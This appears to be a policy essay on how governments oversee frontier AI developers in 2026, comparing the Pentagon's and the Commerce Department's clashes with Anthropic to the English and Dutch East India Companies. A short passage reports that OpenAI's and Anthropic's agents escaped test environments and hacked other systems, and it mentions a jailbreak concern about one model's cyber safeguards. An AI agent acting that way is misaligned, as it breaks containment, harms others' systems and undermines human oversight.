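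The center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its findings. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing them.

According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry this will soften the center's findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money. The House science committee has advanced Obernolte's bill to put the center into law, which would make it harder for a president to abolish.

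Even a well-funded center would need access to the models, and American developers submit them voluntarily. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not published it. The five priorities that the center's chief of staff presented in March did not include deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release (NIST, 2026). They were spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

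Britain's AI Security Institute had about eight times the budget of its American counterpart and more than a hundred technical staff by 2025, but it also depends on developers agreeing to let it test their models. The European Union's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on the most advanced models, but it has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. None of the leading developers has its head office in the EU, so the office is far from the people who build the models.

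Governments also get help from the industry they are trying to understand. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it made with the American center to help agencies judge AI models. It is the first benchmark Scale has published through the partnership, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, whose models such a test might cover, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The government would be in a better position if it could also write its own tests, though Meta's stake doesn't make this one bad.

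A government could probably learn to regulate AI developers without building models itself. American officials crash cars into walls, publish the results and set safety standards without building any cars. The Treasury learned how to collect customs duties by checking the tax farmers' accounts. But customs duties changed slowly, and a new AI model may be released before officials have finished testing the last one.

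### Doing the developers' work

No government has trained a model as good as the leading companies' best. The United States could afford the computers, but it would also need the researchers, most of whom work for the developers. The main federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what the best-known researchers earn.

The government could instead take over a developer and keep its staff, much as the Crown did with the excise farmers in 1683. Excise officers had no obvious alternative employer, because only the Crown could levy the tax. An AI researcher who disliked working for the government could move to a competitor, perhaps abroad, unless the government took over all the developers. Taking over a company would give officials its computers and models immediately, but they would need its staff to build the next model.

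### Do technology companies rival states?

Ian Bremmer, the founder of Eurasia Group, coined the word "technopolar" in 2021 for a world in which a few technology companies rival states. His firm says these companies are powerful because they control digital space, where governments have less reach, and provide more and more of the infrastructure that economies need. Eurasia Group concludes that regulating AI well will require giving the companies a formal role in making the rules.

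Bremmer originally described three possible futures. In two, companies displaced governments, and in the third, states took back control of a divided internet. His 2025 follow-up in Foreign Affairs, "The Technopolar Paradox", is about what its subtitle calls a "frightening fusion" of corporate and state power. He discusses it in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*. In a passage reprinted by The Living Library, he also puts more emphasis on the individuals who control the companies and describes their influence as extending from digital space to the physical world.

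Clifford replies to this kind of argument that governments win when their essential interests are at stake. His main example is the East India Company, which Britain nationalized, though only a century after the Battle of Plassey. The Week also points out that technology companies do almost none of the things a state is for, such as building roads, paying pensions or defending people. But a company can have great power over a state without wanting to replace it.

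The two sides mostly discuss different government abilities. Clifford is right that governments can stop companies, but Bremmer's case is stronger on understanding and replacing them, where governments do depend on the companies. His idea of fusion between companies and states also fits 2026 better than his original idea of a contest between them. In September President Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

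Governments can stop an AI developer much more easily than they could stop a chartered company in Asia. They are still in a weak position, though, because they struggle to understand the developer's models and cannot do its work themselves.

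## Two clashes between Washington and AI developers in 2026

The American government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon set out to punish the company for refusing its contract terms, and the two sides are still in court over it. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive, and the company switched off its two best models for all customers worldwide the same night.

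### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it one of four agreements worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

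Anthropic could do little to enforce these limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard its case, wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the following facts were undisputed. Once Anthropic handed the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see what officers typed into it, change it or shut it down. The two prohibitions were therefore only promises in a contract. A model can also refuse a request because of its training, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025, but that agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

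In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

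Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

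Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as essential. They make more sense as bargaining, because carrying out either one would have hurt Anthropic more than giving in. They also suggest that the Pentagon was less confident in its other vendors than Hegseth implied.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

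Many agencies obeyed at once. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models that day, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Within a week, the Treasury had removed it too. The Pentagon, whose systems used Claude more heavily, gave its units 180 days to comply, until about September 1.

Officials kept negotiating. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei on March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice. After seeing the latest draft contract, he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

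Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was the greatest danger to the company. Read literally, it covered Google, which has invested in Anthropic and has its own Pentagon agreement, and Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud business and also works for the military. Losing every customer and supplier that works for the Pentagon would have resembled losing a charter much more than the loss of a contract does.

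### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and challenges under them go to different courts. Lin heard the case under a defense procurement law. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

| | Defense procurement law | Supply chain law of 2018 |
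|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation, March 26 | Refused to block it, April 8 |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by 2–1, September 25 |
| What is left | Government's appeal of the March ruling, on hold | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

Lin's March 26 injunction also blocked Trump's order to the agencies. She found that Anthropic would probably win its claims that the government had retaliated against it for its speech and had denied it a fair process.

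The United States had been at war with Iran since February 28, the day after the posts by Trump and Hegseth. In April, the D.C. Circuit's judges were more concerned about having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war than about a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of American court cases, quotes the passage. It also notes Anthropic's evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so "relatively contained" understated the risk.

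By August, in the San Francisco case, the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic might reach into military systems through a back door, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust a company that criticized them in the press. Lin ruled that the government's actions were unlawful retaliation, and that the procurement law did not let Hegseth ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She struck down the designation, the contractor ban and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI vendor.

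The Pentagon did not treat Lin's ruling as a defeat. On September 3, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defense industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He had a point, because the ruling did not affect the designation under the 2018 law.

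On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

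The main question is whether a supplier can be a supply chain risk because it openly disagrees with its customer. The procurement law defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions refer to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". No American company had received the designation before. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the 2018 law, even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

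The Pentagon's worry was reasonable. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an operation. This is a good reason to buy from another company, which nobody disputes the Pentagon may do. It is a weaker reason to keep contractors from using Claude in their work for the military, and no reason to stop them from using it in their other work.

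The argument from unpredictability has a similar problem. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description is accurate, but it applies equally to the models from OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), Samuel Morse expects the court to agree. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive, but three cases are limited evidence. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was still open in October, paused by the appeals court for the western states until the D.C.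 Circuit ruled.

For now, the courts are letting the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors build, on rather thin grounds. They have not let it stop those contractors from using Claude in their other business, and other agencies may use it again.

### The June order

On June 12, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5 (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). The order was issued under national security export controls and applied inside the United States as well as abroad. It even covered Anthropic's own noncitizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

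American export rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note republished by Mondaq, called the order the first known use of export-control powers on a particular frontier model, and advised other companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check this, which would explain why it turned the models off for everybody. At its request, Amazon's cloud business withdrew them for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

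The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to limit its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was probably right, since people regularly find ways around the safeguards of every leading model.

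The order lasted eighteen days. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30 after a review, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The headline of Brittany Miller's Fox Business report, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), credits Anthropic's work with the government for the decision.

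Most users probably lost little. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was nearly as capable as Fable 5. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days of its release. The same order would do much more damage a year after a model's release, when hospitals and banks had built their systems around it. An American company that used only American staff would lose access along with everyone else.

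OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the administration's request. A request has no legal force, but a developer has good reason to comply when it knows officials can issue an order overnight. This may be the more important precedent, because a quiet delay, unlike an export order, leaves no signed and dated text for customers to challenge or courts to review.

### What a developer can refuse

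Anthropic could say no to Hegseth in February but obeyed the Commerce Department in June, although it thought both were wrong. The February dispute was over the terms of a sale, and a company may normally decline a sale. Export controls are legally binding, and deliberately violating them can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Export controls are also harder to fight in court. Lin ruled for Anthropic partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that American courts generally use to review agency actions. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control statute from that review. A developer could still argue that an order violated its constitutional rights, but it might need months to win, and by then it would have a newer model to sell.

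Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so the dispute did not test whether the government can compel a developer as well as stop one. The law might well oblige a company to hand over a model it already has. It is much less clear that the law could oblige researchers to retrain a model for a task they think it cannot do safely, or that they would do the retraining well. The Pentagon wanted Claude without the two prohibitions and has not obtained it.

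The government's behavior is the best evidence on whether it could replace Anthropic. OpenAI was ready with a deal at once, and civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. But the Pentagon wanted six months to stop using Claude in its own systems, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time.

Anthropic's new model, Mythos, then made the company harder to replace. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would provide Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei was discussing collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos at about the same time. The government could find another supplier for most of what Claude did, but it wanted the best tool for finding flaws in its own software.

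### Pressure from other governments

AI developers also have to deal with governments other than Washington's. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the break-in at Hugging Face. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI law, so the Commission may first have to show that it has the power to act.

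The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits, while California accuses OpenAI of having too few safeguards. A developer that satisfies one government may get into trouble with another.

### Days instead of years

The English East India Company could disregard its government for much longer. In 1784 Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". Over the next two decades the company fought Mysore twice and the Marathas once, and took territory from both. Richard Wellesley, the most aggressive of its governors-general, arrived in 1798, and London did not replace him until 1805. Ministers approved of some of these wars, so the company was not always defying them, but any objections they had came half a year after the events.

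Anthropic had three days between the ultimatum and the ban in February, and a few hours in June. By the supervision ratio, Washington was still slightly late with Fable 5. If officials first heard of the model when Anthropic released it, after three months of preparation, their order came 93 days after the start of a 90-day process, a ratio of about 1.03, compared with 5.5 for Plassey.

The order came late but still worked because Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it can control and could withdraw it from customers. London could not undo a conquest, and no government could have recalled Fable 5 if Anthropic had published its trained parameters. On a smaller scale, Anthropic could not switch off the copy of Claude that the military was already running.

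In both cases the government acted before it worked out its reasons. Michael's memo came three days after Trump's order, and Commerce finished its review of Fable 5 only after every customer had lost access.

The chartered companies' long defiance of London is a misleading guide to AI developers, because Washington can stop a developer within days. It has not yet, however, made one supply a model on terms the developer has refused.

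## Why governments hold back: debt, rivalry and dependence

A government that can discipline a company may choose not to. The US government made Anthropic switch off two models in one night, yet it still lets developers decide whether to submit their models for testing. The British government was lenient with the East India Company for long periods because the company lent it money, brought in taxes and was useful against the Dutch and the French, and because its collapse would have hurt people in Britain who had nothing to do with India.

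### What the state owed the company

By 1744 the state owed the company £4.2 million for loans it had made in return for its privileges. That was equal to between 5% and 6% of the national debt in 1748, when the war with France ended. The terms of the loans mattered more than the amount, because Parliament could leave the money unpaid as long as the company kept its monopoly but had to repay it before ending the monopoly. A minister who wanted to open the Asian trade to everyone therefore had to find £4.2 million as well as win a majority.

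Holding government debt also made it easier for the company to borrow. According to Marcuzzi and Terzi, a company that held so much of it looked extremely safe, so it could take large loans from the Bank of England and sell its own bonds. In 1769, Edmund Burke compared such companies to "fiscal departments of government".

Taxes were another reason for the government to hold back. In the company's last years as a trader, tea duties brought in more than £3 million a year, about a tenth of the government's revenue. Other importers would have owed the same duties, but it was much easier to tax one company that sold all its tea at auction in London. Legislators also had their own money at stake. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held the company's stock or were paid by it, according to Mukunda's column in The Star.

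### The credit crisis of 1772

The company was in trouble before the banks were. After it won the right to tax Bengal, its shareholders expected to get rich. The directors raised the dividend to 12.5%, and the government took £400,000 a year. Meanwhile the army in India cost more, the famine of 1770 cut revenue, and about 17 million pounds of unsold tea eventually piled up in London.

Employees in Bengal made things worse when they sent their fortunes home. They paid cash into the company's treasury in Calcutta and received *bills of exchange*, written promises that the London office would pay them later. This suited the officials in Bengal, who could spend the cash at once. The directors had limited these bills in 1768 and 1769, but *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009) describes growing unease in the summer of 1771, when people in London realized that the company's employees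 had far exceeded the limits.

Alexander Fordyce, a Scottish banker in London, bet heavily that the company's shares would fall. According to City AM's *On this day*, his position reached £850,000, most of it funded with borrowed money. In May 1772 the shares rose sharply, and he lost £300,000. He was right about the company, but a few months too early. He fled to France on June 9, and his bank stopped paying its creditors the next day.

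The panic spread through bills of exchange, which merchants and banks passed around like money. Everyone who had signed a bill was liable for its full amount, so a failure could ruin firms that had never dealt with Fordyce. The New York Federal Reserve blog post *The First Global Credit Crisis* (Liberty Street Economics, 2022) traces the failures from London to Scotland, where the Ayr Bank was an early casualty, and then to Amsterdam, where the major bank Clifford failed that winter. Dutch investors were already exposed to bad loans because they had put more than 40 million guilders into mortgages on Caribbean plantations since 1766. The Bank of England lent to the largest London bill dealers so that they could support their own clients.

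The Bank was less willing to keep lending to the East India Company, which needed short-term credit to pay its bills. In July, according to Dalrymple's history of the company, the directors asked the Bank for £400,000, and two weeks later for £300,000 more. The Bank lent them £200,000. In August they told the government privately that they needed another £1 million. In September the company defaulted on its payments to the Treasury, according to Mises Wiki's *Crisis of 1772*. Adam Smith later wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that the company was behind on its £400,000 annual payments to the Treasury and on its customs duties, owed the Bank a large sum, and had accepted more than £1.2 million in bills from India.

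In 1773 Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million at 4% interest. It also suspended the company's yearly £400,000 payment to the government and capped its dividend at 6% until the company repaid the loan. The loan was about an eighth of the government's annual revenue, which was then a little over £10 million. An eighth of American federal revenue in 2025 would be $650 billion.

The government had good reasons to rescue the company. If it failed, the Treasury would lose a debtor and a taxpayer, and probably Bengal too. The politician Thomas Pownall equated its collapse with "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire". But according to the University of Cambridge, the government also seized the opportunity to take partial control of the company, through the Regulating Act of 1773. The deal also let the company sell tea directly to the American colonies, where protesters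 in Boston threw it into the harbor that December.

### Rivalry, leniency and reform

Marcuzzi and Terzi think that rivalry between states explains much of this leniency. In their account, a government that competes with other powers abroad comes to rely on its strongest company there. Curbing the company might help a rival, so the government supports the company instead, and its privileges become harder to remove. Reform comes only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore, and by then reform is expensive.

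Some companies put their own quarrels ahead of their government's foreign policy. The Dutch company worked to undermine a reconciliation between the Dutch republic and Portugal. After its men killed English company employees at Ambon, in what is now Indonesia, it resisted a settlement for decades, although the Dutch republic and England had common enemies in Europe. As for reform, the Dutch state took over its company in 1795, when it was practically bankrupt, and the British government took over India only after the uprising of 1857.

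The evidence that reform follows crises is better than the evidence that rivalry causes leniency. The government chartered the company's English competitor in 1698, just after a long war with France, and Parliament opened the Indian trade in 1813, while Britain was still fighting Napoleon. Rivalry with France did not protect the company either time. Marcuzzi and Terzi themselves mention another explanation for the Dutch leniency. The republic's political and commercial elites belonged to the same families, so those who would have disciplined the company were often related to its owners.

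If they are right, though, their advice is sensible. They doubt that a government will weaken its own national champion while competing with rival states, so they mostly recommend making the state less dependent on the company, for example by paying to keep a second supplier in business. They write about SpaceX, which launches most of the world's satellites, but the advice would apply to any AI developer that got as far ahead.

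### AI developers as borrowers

No frontier AI developer lends to the state as the East India Company did. Instead, developers would like the state's help with their own borrowing. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a government guarantee that would make it easier to finance AI infrastructure. After critics attacked the idea online, she restated it as a more general call for government and industry to play their parts, as Wheeler (2025) recounts in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*. The People United's campaign letter, *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, says that OpenAI has also asked the White House for tax credits and loans and offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. A stake would give officials a financial interest in OpenAI's success, much as payments of £400,000 a year gave British officials one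 in the East India Company's.

The AI boom may have made government borrowing more expensive. The economist Dean Baker reports a common view that AI spending caused most of the roughly one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate on ten-year government bonds over the past year, though he is not sure he agrees (*Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, 2026).

Tax revenue is a closer parallel. The federal government arranged to take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from sales of older chips to China, which gives it a direct interest in those sales. California depends on AI even more, because its income tax receipts rise and fall with the stock market, and its Legislative Analyst said in November 2025 that enthusiasm for AI was driving those receipts up. Yet California had passed the first American law on frontier AI developers two months earlier, so such dependence does not always lead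 to leniency.

### The weight of AI in the economy

The fear that a company's failure would hurt everyone else is much easier to find in 2026. On November 12 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after admitting an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China, which Beijing denies. AI companies lost $500 billion in market value in the first six days of the scandal. President Trump and his advisers pressed the board to reinstate Huang, which it did on November 23. Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher that morning (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*), and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7% during the day.

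Trump wrote that the country needed Huang's leadership for the sake of "the American Economy", and later said he had prevented a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace (2026), *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that his allies had argued Huang was "too big to fail". This is direct evidence that fear for the economy influenced the White House.

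Another influence on Trump was the claim by Huang's allies that hostile officials in the intelligence agencies were persecuting him. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) adds that Huang is a donor to Trump's White House ballroom and that Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside institutions manage the president's portfolio and that he has no say in it. Members of Parliament who owned East India Company stock had no such arrangement, but both cases raise the suspicion that personal investments influenced policy.

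Nvidia also makes chips, not frontier models, so it is an inference that officials would do as much for OpenAI or Anthropic. The inference is reasonable because a developer's collapse would hurt the companies that sell it chips and computing power.

The economy's dependence on AI is harder to measure than the stock market suggests. In the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, business investment at 12.7%, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Baker thinks that AI accounted for almost all the growth in investment, and that gains in share prices drove consumer spending. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist quoted by Columbia Business School, goes further: "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

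That is probably too strong, because America imports many of the chips and computers that go into its data centers, and imports do not count toward its output. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that spending on computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips took away. The calculation leaves out construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic, so AI's true contribution is probably positive but well below the headline figures. An economist quoted in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) also thought AI was supporting growth but was not its only source.

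### The bailout debate

The largest technology companies have spent about $800 billion this year on data centers and equipment, and they are borrowing a growing share of it. In June, West (2026) cited to the Senate Banking Committee a forecast by Morgan Stanley analysts that big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. Banks, insurers and pension funds are among the lenders, so a failure could, as in 1772, cause losses for people who never chose to invest in the industry. In January, the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate.

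Opponents of a bailout have organized before anyone in government has offered one. In October, House Democrats introduced a resolution that would leave failing AI companies to the ordinary bankruptcy process (More Perfect Union, 2026). After the Nvidia affair, Senator Bernie Sanders said that "Big Tech oligarchs" should pay for any rescue (Common Dreams, *‘Too Big to Fail’?*, 2026). Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (2026) that a bill now before Congress already contains giveaways to the industry.

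Senator Adam Schiff makes the fullest case for ruling out a government rescue of AI companies. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff 2026), he argues that investors may be taking large risks because they expect the government to rescue them, as it rescued the banks in 2008, and that they would probably be more careful if Congress ruled out a rescue now. He says that AI already represents 3.6% of the American economy, but he appears to have misread Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that investment in AI will average about that share between 2025 and 2032.

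The promise in Schiff's proposal would be hard to keep during a crisis, because a resolution passed in 2026 would not bind the Congress that had to deal with a crash. The British government was still collecting £400,000 a year from the East India Company when the company ran out of money, and within a year the government was lending to the company. The lesson from 1773 may be to decide in advance what the government would demand in return for a loan.

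### Soldiers and officials as customers

American agencies have taken up AI models quickly, partly because developers made them almost free. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. That December the Pentagon opened a site that gives its roughly three million staff access to chatbots. OpenAI works with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones, and Mukunda notes reports that American forces used Anthropic's models in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

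Plenty of evidence shows that the government uses these models, but little shows that using them makes it lenient toward their makers. The Pentagon relied on Claude and still punished Anthropic, though officials became friendlier once they wanted Mythos. Because several developers sell similar models, an agency can quarrel with one and still buy from the others.

### China as an argument

Officials and companies regularly cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, on the grounds that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and its companies needed freedom from burdensome rules. OpenAI had made a similar case to the White House that March. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman observes that most states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear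 of losing a competitive advantage. It is less clear that competition is what motivates governments, because people who oppose regulation for other reasons can also cite China.

Rivalry can also justify stricter rules. In April 2025, competition with China led the government to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there without a license. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. That summer the government allowed the sales in return for its 15% share of the revenue. Anthropic has been warning the administration that Nvidia's chips power the Chinese models that are catching up.

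Governments have also placed burdens on developers. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. The industry does not always get its way in elections either. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a Democratic primary for Congress in New York this year, and the winner had co-sponsored the state's AI safety bill. Even Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helped to bring Huang back, said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

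Governments were reluctant to discipline chartered companies, and fear of a market crash and of China can make them lenient with AI developers too. However, AI developers do not finance the state as the East India Company did.

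## Foreign investors and the home state

Dutch investors owned 30% of the English East India Company's stock by 1767, according to *Time-varying price discovery in the eighteenth century* (Bell, Brooks and Taylor, 2016). Foreign and overseas accounts together held almost 40% in the 1760s. The company had one home state, the state where a company is founded, based and most directly subject to law, but its owners lived in several. So having foreign owners does not distinguish AI developers from chartered companies.

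### Dutch money in the English company

By the end of the seventeenth century, the Dutch had large savings to invest, and the big English companies offered better growth prospects than Dutch stocks. Investors traded the East India Company's stock in both Amsterdam and London, and boats carried mail between the two countries twice a week. Bell and colleagues find that trading in London did more to set the price, but trading in Amsterdam also contributed.

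Dutch owners had much less influence over the company. Stockholders had to vote in person in London, and few in Amsterdam would have crossed the North Sea for that. They also had no say in Parliament, which could cut their income. The cap of 1773 lowered the dividend from 12.5% to 6%. If the Dutch still held 30% of the company's roughly £3.2 million of stock, the cut cost them about £62,000 a year, though the company could not have kept paying the old rate for long.

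The English company fought the Dutch even though some of its shareholders were Dutch. Britain attacked the Dutch republic in December 1780, and in November 1781 the company's troops helped to capture Negapatam, the Dutch company's main base on India's southeast coast. Foreign holdings in the English company had shrunk greatly by about 1820, but neither their growth nor their decline seems to have changed whose orders it followed.

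### The Ostend and Swedish companies

Foreign money was even more important to some of the smaller companies. English and Dutch merchants whose own countries' monopolies shut them out of the Asian trade could invest in voyages under another flag. Between 1715 and 1723, 34 ships sailed to Asia from Ostend, now in Belgium but then under Austrian rule. Flemish, English, Dutch and French syndicates paid for them, according to *The Ostend East-India Company*, a map dealer's short history.

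In December 1722, the Austrian emperor, Charles VI, chartered a company to take over this trade. Its rules let foreigners own up to half of the stock (Baguet, 2015, *Politics and commerce*). The emperor named the seven directors by decree, including Thomas Ray, an Irishman with business partners in London. Shareholders could vote only if they owned at least twelve shares, which cost 12,000 guilders, or about 28 years' income for an average household. In 1723, 71% of shareholders owned fewer than twelve.

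In 1723 the British Parliament passed *An act to prevent His Majesty's subjects from subscribing* to an East India company in the Austrian Netherlands. The text in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, also forbade them to encourage or promote one. Britain then put pressure on the emperor, who needed other powers to accept his daughter Maria Theresa as his heir. He suspended the company in 1727 and abolished it in 1731, although its tea had earned profits of up to 218%. Baguet thinks the company was easy to give up because few people at court in Vienna had a stake in it. Officials and city politicians together held 20% of the shares in 1723 and 10% by 1731.

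In March 1728 the Ostend company's directors set up a secret venture with 1.2 million guilders and sent ships to Bengal and China under Polish or Prussian flags, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ostend East India Company*. Other investors turned to Sweden. On June 14, 1731, the Swedish crown granted a trade monopoly to Niklas Sahlgren, Henric König and Colin Campbell (*The Swedish East India Company SOIC*). Campbell was a Scot who had worked for the Ostend company. The new company drew on Ostend's expertise and sources of money, according to the University of Warwick, and financiers from Ghent invested in it.

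Sweden could give these investors a legal home but little protection. In October 1733, troops of the English and French companies destroyed the Swedes' new trading post at Porto Novo in southern India, according to Madras Courier's *The Forgotten Swedish Gambit That Shook The English East India Company*. Investors could choose which ruler to trade under, but they then depended on how much he wanted the company and how well he could defend it.

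### Who owns the AI developers

An investor in an AI developer may have a claim on its profits, a vote, or both, but neither determines whose law the company has to obey. Anthropic's largest owners are easier to identify now because the company went public in November 2026.

| Developer | Largest known owners | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, the seven founders about 13% | A trust chooses most of them |
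| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27% and the OpenAI Foundation about 26% (October 2025), SoftBank about 11% (December 2025) | The foundation |
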